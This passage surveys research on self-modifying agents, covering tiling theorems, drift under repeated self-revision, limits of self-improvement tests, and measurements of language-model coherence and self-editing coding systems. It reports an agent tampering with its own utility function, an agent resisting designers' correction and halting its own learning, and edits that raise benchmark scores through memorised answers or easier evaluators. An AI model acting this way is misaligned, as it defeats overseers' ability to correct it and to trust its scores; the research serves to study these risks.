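Demski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They also note that an agent may satisfy the assumption by overestimating itself. A robot that expected 12 from its choice on Tuesday would also have no reason to fix the route, so a design can tile because the agent is overconfident.

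An alternative version of the theorem requires faith in the choice of a single action, whatever the agent supposes about its other response. In exchange, the agent must be certain that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another. This excludes some ordinary cases. For example, if the valley were worth 5 instead of 3 without a charge, the best route would depend on whether the robot had charged. Action coordination could still hold, because the hill is still the better route when considered separately, as long as the robot thinks it has more than a 20% chance of charging.

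Limited self-modification is also a severe restriction. Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can relax it but not remove it, especially for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The proof also relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability distributions can't always represent without contradiction.

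### Learning to trust one's own choices

An earlier, more restricted result applies to an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day the agent chooses one of two actions, and a known function gives the utility of the whole infinite sequence of actions. The agent considers letting some other efficiently computable program make its next k choices. In the long run, its expected gain from doing so, relative to how much each day's action can still change the total utility, tends to zero or becomes negative.

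This result also depends on a kind of faith, because it assumes the agent will learn that "whatever I choose today" is worth as much as the specific action that looks best, even if it has behaved unusually for up to k days. The number k has to stay fixed because small doubts add up. If the doubts are independent, an agent that is 99% sure of itself on each day is only 37% sure over 100 days. The rival program can't react to the environment or to the inductor's prices, so the agent can calculate the rival's actions in advance and never has to trust a reasoner it can't predict. The agent evaluates alternatives by inserting different actions into the utility function while leaving any predictions of its behaviour unchanged, so it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

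*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to avoid long chains of trust by having the agent look only one step ahead. At each step, it picks an action and a successor. The argument is that if the first agent maximises expected utility, all its successors will too. It has four assumptions:

- **Abstract and specific choices have equal value.** "Whatever I choose" must be worth the same as the action the agent will in fact choose. Some causal decision theorists violate this when they play matching pennies against an excellent predictor. They lose every time, but each time they calculate that the other side of the coin would have won. They come to value each side at 0.5 and "whatever I choose" at 0.
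- **The environment is fair.** It can't penalise an action just because an expected-utility maximiser chose it.
- **The agent can copy its rivals' next moves.** Suppose it would earn a reward for performing a dance but isn't sure of the steps, and another program knows them. If it can calculate the program's next move, it can make that move itself. If it can't, it may do better by becoming the other program.
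- **The agent trusts its later expectations.** This trust must hold even on the supposition that it will take a particular action.

The argument for the last assumption is weak. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes the assumption as false in general but plausible if the agent is certain to learn by the next step whether the supposition is true. A commenter objected that a logical inductor doesn't become certain of every truth, since some truths are undecidable. The argument's proponent replied that it needs only suppositions the agent can settle that day, but later became less confident even of this. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores by taking an action it doesn't consider best. But without exploration, the agent has no reliable estimates for actions it never takes.

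An unreviewed note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that the agent need not know the exact value of its future choice. It replaces faith in joint argmax with a version that allows a shortfall, such as the robot's 0.4. If the other assumptions hold exactly, the later steps of the proof don't enlarge this shortfall, so the agent can prefer a rewrite by at most 0.4. This part follows directly from the original chain. In the rest of the note, the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns their values by testing hypotheses, as in the theory of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. The note claims that the agent's preference for a rewrite, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

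The claim still requires that each rewrite change only one response and that the environment be fair. One version also requires that the agent's probabilities for its response to one observation not depend on its response to the other. Another version instead requires that the agent's actual Monday action be at least as good as any alternative, whatever it does on Tuesday. A third version needs neither of those two conditions, but the agent must try every pair of actions infinitely often while exploring in a shrinking fraction of rounds, and the values of the pairs must stay constant over time. The robot must therefore keep trying Tuesday's valley route, but less and less often.

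Even if the proofs are correct, an average that tends to zero is a weak guarantee for an agent that can change itself permanently. Suppose the robot prefers a rewrite by 0.4 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has no such preference in other rounds. This happens ten times in the first 1,000 rounds, so the average is 0.004 and keeps falling, but the robot needs to act on the preference only once to become a different agent.

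The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own logical inductor instead of sharing its parent's prices. The two would then disagree about some values, and the parent would need a reason to defer to the successor. Demski is now researching a similar question. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one inductor should trust the other.

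## What happens when revisions are repeated

An agent that can rewrite itself once can usually do so again, and a flaw too small to matter in one change may not stay small over a hundred. "Stable" can mean three different things for such an agent:

- It sees no reason to change its rule again.
- If its rule is slightly wrong, the error doesn't grow over later changes.
- The sequence of rules it adopts settles down to a limit.

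Immodest rules are stable in the first sense, and so are agents that satisfy the tiling theorems. This doesn't make them stable in the second sense. Suppose an agent has a caution setting between 0 and 1, and uses its current setting to work out which setting would be best. At setting x, it recommends

0.5 + m × (x − 0.5),

or the nearest number between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of m, an agent at exactly 0.5 has no reason to change. The table shows what happens if a slip leaves it at 0.51.

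| m | Next five settings | Where the sequence ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 | At 1 |
| −1 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | Nowhere, because it alternates forever |
| 0.5 | 0.505, 0.503, 0.501, 0.501, 0.500 | At 0.5 |

In the first row, the sequence converges even though the error grows, because the setting reaches its maximum and stays there. The error in the second row never grows, but the sequence never converges. Credences scored by absolute error behave like the first row. An agent with a credence of 1/2 has no reason to move, but at 0.51 the agent minimizes expected error by moving to certainty.

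A rule can be stable in all three senses and still be bad. In Lewis's example of a bag of ten balls, an agent using λ is advised to switch to 9λ/(10 + λ). Near 0, each switch reduces λ by about a tenth, so small errors die out, and the agent approaches the wildly overconfident straight rule (λ = 0) from any starting point. In an economic model from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), repeatedly updating a conjecture always leads to a limit, but the limit may depend on the initial conjecture.

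### Present goals and future goals

Whether an agent wants to change again depends on how it values its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

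In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per move if it stays as it is and 0.1 if it no longer cares about winning. Counting from the first move after the change, three kinds of agent would value their options as follows.

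| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of staying the same | Value of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, because nothing can beat a guaranteed utility of 1 at every step. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it assumes it will keep playing as before, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the change, so it keeps its utility function as it is.

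Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy isn't harmed by being able to modify itself. Handing over to a successor that would do worse after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, so it wouldn't be optimal. Any successor the agent chooses must therefore also act optimally, and the same argument applies to that successor's choice of successor. The proof assumes that the agent's utilities and its beliefs about the world don't depend on the modifications themselves, which is similar to the fairness assumptions in the tiling theorems.

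An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Such an agent may adopt a policy under which it would act badly, but only in situations it will never reach.

Under the theorem, the agent preserves its original utility function whether or not it is a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will resist correction. If the function was supposed to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to stop that learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore, since trying apparently inferior options lowers expected utility. That would be a problem for some of the results on learning to trust one's own choices, because they require the agent to keep exploring.

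### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to an agent that isn't perfectly rational. They considered four imperfections and calculated the most an agent could lose from step t onward. The last column uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the agent can obtain at most 10.

| Imperfection | Largest loss from step t on | Example |
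| --- | --- | --- |
| Its choices can be worse than the best by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.08 at step 21, 0.68 at step 41, 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is off by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
| It discounts the future too heavily | Set by the true and mistaken discount factors | The same at every step |

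Only the first imperfection lets the loss grow exponentially. An agent with a mistaken utility function or mistaken beliefs still chooses the best action according to that utility function and those beliefs. It judges every proposed change by the same slightly wrong standard, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem, its successors are as good as it was by that standard.

The formula for the first imperfection has a short proof. If the agent loses δ from step t on, that loss is γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when discounted back to step 1. The initial policy can't fall short by more than ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the agent adopts a new policy at every step. The first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad one, so the agent gets nothing from step 67 on. The initial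 policy still counts as very nearly optimal, because the loss discounted to step 1 is less than 0.01 out of a possible 10.

The limit of ε applies to the initial policy, not to its successors. By step 61, the loss from the agent's policy exceeds 5. If the agent could hold each new policy to the original limit, the loss would never exceed ε. But an agent that makes mistakes may also make them when checking for mistakes. Tětek and colleagues note that knowing about its own errors wouldn't necessarily help the agent, because its reasoning about them is subject to the same error.

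Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. The largest possible loss doubles about every 7 steps if γ is 0.9 and about every 69 steps if γ is 0.99. An agent that cares so little about the distant future loses almost nothing by its initial standard. The decline matters if the agent or its designers discounted the future only to make the calculations manageable but care what happens at step 67.

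The limit also applies to the average loss over what the agent might observe. With the same numbers, the agent could adopt a successor that fails completely after an initial observation of probability 0.001, because the expected loss is only 0.009. If ε is 0, the formula gives a loss of 0, which is Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Tětek and colleagues argue that this guarantee holds only with probability 1, so the agent could still fail after observations it considered impossible. Everitt and colleagues rule out such failures by assuming that the agent gives every observation a positive probability.

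### No test accepts exactly the improvements

An agent could try to prevent this kind of decline by testing every change before making it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any test could accept all improvements and nothing else. They treat agents as computer programs. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A change from program p to program q is an improvement if q has the higher score.

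Suppose there were a test that always finishes, and that accepts a change exactly when it is an improvement. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, a program can use its own code in its calculations, so there is a program q that does the following:

1. It runs the test on the change from p to q.
2. If the test accepts the change, it outputs 0.
3. If the test rejects the change, it outputs 1.

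If the test accepts the change, q scores 0 and the change isn't an improvement. If the test rejects it, q scores 1 and the change is an improvement. The test is wrong either way, so no such test exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to restating Rice's theorem (1953). By that theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed p, being an improvement on p is a property of this kind. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang derive the same conclusion directly from Rice's theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). Moser and colleagues' version has the advantage of constructing a specific program that defeats the test.

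The argument also extends to a search procedure that only has to find one improvement on a list if the list contains any. The list starts with a program that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, and every other entry is p. The search fails even if it can read the code that generates the list. No randomised test can keep its probability of error to 1/3 or less on every change, either.

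A test can meet half of the requirement by rejecting every change, so that it never accepts a bad one, or by accepting every change, so that it never misses a good one. The Gödel machine requires proof before it accepts a change. This also keeps out bad changes and is more useful than rejecting everything, but Moser and colleagues show that any such test based on a fixed and sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements.

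### Bounded tests and the drift they allow

The impossibility disappears if the agent sets limits in advance. Suppose it considers at most B proposals, spends a limited time generating each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It scores a program 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. The agent can then try every proposal and adopt the first with a higher score than its current program. This procedure always finishes. It adopts only programs that are better by the bounded score, and it always finds one if the proposals include one and the agent can generate them all in time. The self-referential program now scores 0 because it has to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

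Some comparisons between update rules fall within such limits. The coin observer can use her own prior to compare conditionalization and the halfway rule exactly over three tosses, because there are only eight sequences to check.

But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise over repeated changes while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct an example with an even number of tasks, where a program should output 1 on each task. The initial program solves them all but takes just over T steps on each. Each new version solves one more task quickly and stops solving another. With six tasks, the scores are as follows.

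| Version | Quick and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third change | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent accepts every change, though each makes it worse. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the test. The bounded score can rise at most six times, so any such sequence has to end, and convergence therefore doesn't protect the agent. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost successes.

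The example depends on a test so strict that a perfect program scores 0. A time limit can make the test miss successes, but it can't make failures count as successes, so the true score is never lower than the bounded one. If the initial program did five of the six tasks quickly and the sixth slowly, a revised program could only get a higher bounded score by doing all six correctly. The possible loss is therefore limited to the successes the test misses at the start. This limit doesn't hold if the test can also count wrong answers as right.

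### Worst cases and ordinary revisions

These constructions show that certain guarantees are impossible, but Moser and colleagues say the results don't rule out self-improvement or useful tests for restricted settings. The self-referential program is unlikely to matter much to someone deciding whether to lower a prior from 1/2 to 1/100, because that proposal doesn't depend on whether she accepts it. The program matters more if whatever generates the proposals can learn what the test accepts. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to exploit but doesn't make it correct, and each acceptance or rejection reveals something about the test.

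Tětek and colleagues' result is also a worst case. They assume the agent can make any change at any time and nobody outside can correct it. They also strictly limit the size of errors without considering how likely each error is. They expect more realistic assumptions to give similar long-run results, but they haven't shown this. Of these problems, drift seems the most relevant to ordinary revisions, because it requires only a test that misses something and changes that happen to sacrifice what the test misses. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), for instance, language models that repeatedly edited themselves sometimes accepted changes that produced no detectable improvement.

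*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines agents that use limited data to judge changes to their own learning methods. A series of reasonable-looking changes can lead such an agent to a family of predictors too flexible for its data, so that a good fit no longer indicates that it will predict well. To keep a general guarantee against this, the agent has to limit the flexibility of the whole set of predictors its changes could ever lead to.

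Under more favourable assumptions, small gains can accumulate reliably. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that rewrites its own prompts, code and tools while its underlying language model stays the same. It accepts a change only if tests on a sample of tasks support a minimum gain above zero after allowing for sampling error. Suppose it considers 20 changes, each with at most a 0.25% chance of being accepted when its true gain is below the stated minimum. If it accepts ten of them, each with a minimum gain of 0.01, there is at least a 95% probability that its average reward has risen by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent keeps a running total of its chances of error, much as Weinstein's agent does with its paradigm shifts.

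This guarantee holds only if the tasks and the reward stay the same and the agent collects new test results for its current version after each change. The reward must also measure what the agent cares about, or the gains will be only in a substitute measure. Cai and colleagues show that when performance is high, the remaining gains are too small to stand out from the sampling error and the losses the test has to allow for. The agent then rejects every further change, including real improvements, unless it runs more tests or measures those losses more precisely.

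## How learned systems update and edit themselves

The language model inside Cai and colleagues' agent never changes, but other systems can also change their language models. A language model is a trained network that reads a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Training sets its numerical parameters, called weights. A system built on a language model can change in three ways, and different standards of coherence apply to each.

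As a model reads more context, its predictions change but its weights don't. The weights define a single function from contexts to probabilities, so the model is applying a fixed update rule, which may or may not agree with conditionalization. Training replaces that function with another. The model doesn't plan this change, so Lewis's argument, which concerns planned updates, doesn't apply to it. The system may also revise its rule by editing its own code, prompts or training data, which raises the question of whether it has good reason to trust its successor.

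### Predictions as the context grows

Suppose a model is given the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and assigns heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. It then generates 25 more tosses by sampling from its own predictions, and these are added to its input. Its probability of heads will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over many runs should still be 0.6, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. This requirement is a version of the martingale condition.

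In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With 50 real coin tosses and 25 invented ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 invented tosses, failures were more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn from context in a Bayesian way. They concede that their tasks were small and artificial, and that rare lapses add up over a long sequence.

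Failing this test doesn't expose a model to a Dutch book on the tosses. Its successive predictions multiply to give a probability for every possible sequence, so a bookmaker who bets on one toss at a time can't be sure of a profit. A coherent agent that thought the coin was wearing down would also fail, because it would assign later tosses different probabilities from the next one. Failing shows that the model treats the order of the tosses as relevant, although the researchers generated them independently.

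He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how beliefs change when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A second model read each step and rated the first model's confidence from 0 to 1. They then fitted the equation

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

across many questions. If nobody can predict the change from the starting belief, M is 0. A positive M means that beliefs that start high tend to gain more, or lose less, than beliefs that start low.

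Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions about which conference papers to accept. They measured M, the slope of the change in a model's belief against its initial belief. If M is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't move on average, a belief of 0.8 gains an average of 0.03 with each step of reasoning. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for the contested opinions and 0.086 for the papers. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Unexpectedly, the three exceptions all came from paper decisions in which the prompt told the model to stick to its initial view. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, M was never significantly different from 0.

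A positive M is evidence of bias, but it doesn't prove a violation of Reflection, which concerns what the agent itself expects. Consider an overcautious agent that starts with a credence of 0.6 in claims that are true nine times in ten. Its credence will usually rise as it finds evidence, even if it conditionalizes perfectly. Someone with a record of its past answers could make money on average by buying bets early and selling them late, but they would be using information the agent lacks, and they could lose on any single question. Harmless caution is a less likely explanation for the forecasting results, because forecasts were less accurate where M was higher. He and colleagues did not find this link for the paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy standard. The researchers tested only how models respond to their own reasoning, and left responses to new outside evidence for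 later work.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all their earlier answers in the context. They read the probabilities directly from the network, so they didn't need a second model to judge confidence. In their main example, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a test of common-sense knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B got 78% of the questions right when asked directly but only 50% when it answered repeatedly without any correction. Starting the context with five answers that the model had given independently restored accuracy to 78% and reduced the drift. Further training that pushed the model's early predictions towards its later ones also reduced the drift.

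Less drift didn't always mean better-calibrated probabilities. On the same test, the five starting answers increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20, but combining them with the extra training reduced it to 0.07. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy the martingale condition and still be wrong about how reliable it is. They also note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the condition to hold.

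In games, models' coherence seems to get worse with time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models changed their beliefs, such as those about an opponent's strategy, with how Bayes' rule would change them. The two agreed fairly well at first, but the correlation weakened as the interaction went on. Games may differ in this way from tests where a model rereads its answers to one question because each round adds new observations to keep track of.

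Models update their probabilities much more accurately when they can calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested them on twenty questions and on an invented science of proteins. The protein task used made-up names and randomly generated probabilities so that models couldn't rely on memory. The researchers supplied the prior, let the model choose experiments, and compared its new probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the same results. Models that answered without extended reasoning generally violated the rule. Modern reasoning models computed the right answer exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

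This suggests that many of the earlier failures were calculation errors, but it doesn't show that the same models follow Bayes' rule when nobody supplies the prior. Similarly, a student who can solve any exercise on conditional probability may still hold incoherent opinions about the next election.

### Arbitrage against a model's forecasts

The sure profit that a bettor could make from a set of forecasts, using a Dutch book, measures how incoherent they are. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Each check used a group of logically related questions, which the model answered separately. The model failed a check if the available profit was at least as large as the profit available against someone who gave a claim 50% and its negation 60%.

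The table gives o1-mini's results on four of the checks. The last column shows how closely incoherence was related to inaccuracy across all the forecasters in the analysis. The first figure in each pair is for questions from prediction sites, and the second for questions based on news articles.

| Check | What should hold | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
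| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy, but the negation check was unreliable. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

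One program asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the arbitrage between them. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment. However, the program didn't reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately, even though the checks were meant to indicate forecasting ability. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass three of the four checks in the table.

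Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest sure profit that any combination of bets could produce. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), the profit is

max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (1 if event i happens, otherwise 0, minus pᵢ)].

This also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any single probability. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return the next day, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the combined range. A bookmaker who divides a dollar equally among three bets, buying each part and selling the whole, makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. He needs to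 know only the model's probabilities and that the two ranges make up the third.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

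GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions in one prompt, but less coherent in the main test, where it answered each in a separate session without access to the others. The separate sessions resemble Christensen's married couple. By Easwaran and Stern's standard, their answers need not agree as closely because the sessions can't coordinate, but a user who relies on several of the answers still bears the combined loss.

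A model's answers in separate sessions also change in response to irrelevant details. Profits against GPT-OSS-120B rose when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and rose even more when the user offered an uninformed hunch of 70%. Some irrelevant remarks increased profits about tenfold. Random variation explains little of the basic incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they studied only stock returns and that their experiments with different prompts used only this model.

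Both sets of tests examine forecasts at one time, and neither carries out Lewis's strategy. A tester carrying it out would ask for the model's price for a bet on H conditional on E, add E to the context, and then ask for its price for H. The conditional check compares three forecasts made before the model sees E, so a model could pass it and still give a forecast for H after seeing E that contradicts its earlier conditional forecast.

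### Changes in training

Developers usually begin by training a language model to minimise logarithmic loss on a large body of text. This loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. But it measures accuracy about what people write, and people often write incoherent probabilities for an event and its negation. Later training can also change the model's behaviour. In the coin experiments, the largest GPT-3 model satisfied the martingale condition better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training the newer models to follow instructions may be the reason.

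Training can also target coherence directly, as Kim and colleagues did with their extra training. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using arbitrage profit as a training signal, since it can be calculated before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass such checks without forecasting any better. Their own adjustment program gives some support to this worry, although it didn't retrain the model.

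Models can deteriorate over generations if each one learns from text that the previous one wrote, a problem known as model collapse. According to Zhang and colleagues, later generations lose the variety of the original data, and even a very small share of generated text can stop additional data from helping. The developers follow the same procedure in every round, but its errors enter the next round's training data.

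### Systems that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model proposes edits to itself by writing training examples and choosing settings such as how long to train on them. Ordinary training then updates the weights. In one experiment, a small Llama model proposed 15 edits for each of 11 puzzles from ARC, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few examples. The researchers applied each edit to a separate copy of the model and rewarded the edit only if that copy solved the puzzle.

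After this practice, the model proposed five edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% of edits by a model without the practice. Without an edit, the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the best settings, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would do on ARC as a whole. The model also did worse with its own edits than with those settings.

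SEAL learns to propose better edits, so it revises part of its own method of revision. But it can't change the reward or the training procedure, which people designed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system, though its experiments, like SEAL's, allow only changes to training data and settings.

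### Systems that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's proof-based machine but tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. The system keeps an archive of agents, chooses some as parents, and has each parent produce a modified version of itself. If one line of agents gets worse, later versions can branch off from an earlier ancestor, so a bad edit is less final than it would be for a single agent that overwrites itself. The archive doesn't prevent drift under a bounded score, because every branch may lose the same ability if the tests don't measure it. The agents also can't change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents.

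Several later systems relax these limits or change how they judge an edit:

- **Hyperagents**, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, and have improved on tasks in more than one field.
- **The Huxley-Gödel Machine** judges an agent partly by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. It can favour an agent that is mediocre now but likely to produce good successors.
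- **Live-SWE-Agent** rewrites its supporting code, especially its tools, while it is working on a software problem.
- **The Red Queen Gödel Machine**, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, but only within limited periods, to keep the standard reasonably stable.

Changing the evaluator seems the riskiest of these, because a higher score may then mean only that the test has become easier. A fixed external test avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues report evidence that current models need one. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In one well-known method, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, but the gains stop after a few rounds.

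These systems use test results to decide which edits to accept, so they are only as reliable as their tests. Developers often score coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. OpenAI audited 138 of these problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

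A test that rejects correct solutions may hide real improvements from a system that selects its own edits, and may allow the limited kind of drift that a strict time limit does. If a model has memorised an answer, however, an edit that helps it recall the answer can raise the score without making the agent better at solving new problems, and the test does not limit how far this can go.

### Are self-edited systems coherent?

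No published study seems to measure the arbitrage available against a system before and after a series of self-edits. Researchers have run the martingale and arbitrage tests on models that weren't editing themselves, while work on self-editing has mostly reported task scores. The extra training by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but the researchers, rather than the model, chose that change, and they did so to improve coherence.

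To test Reflection directly, a researcher could ask the system for its credence in a claim, supposing that its edited successor will give the claim a probability of 0.9. If the answer is well below 0.9, the system expects the edit to make it overconfident on that claim, even if the edit raises its score on coding problems.

Existing results make it hard to predict how such tests would turn out. More accurate models tend to be more coherent, so edits that improve performance might also improve coherence. But Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding a sensible-looking forecasting procedure to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B considerably less coherent. Agents that rewrite their own prompts could easily add such instructions, and a test that scores each answer separately wouldn't detect the resulting inconsistency.
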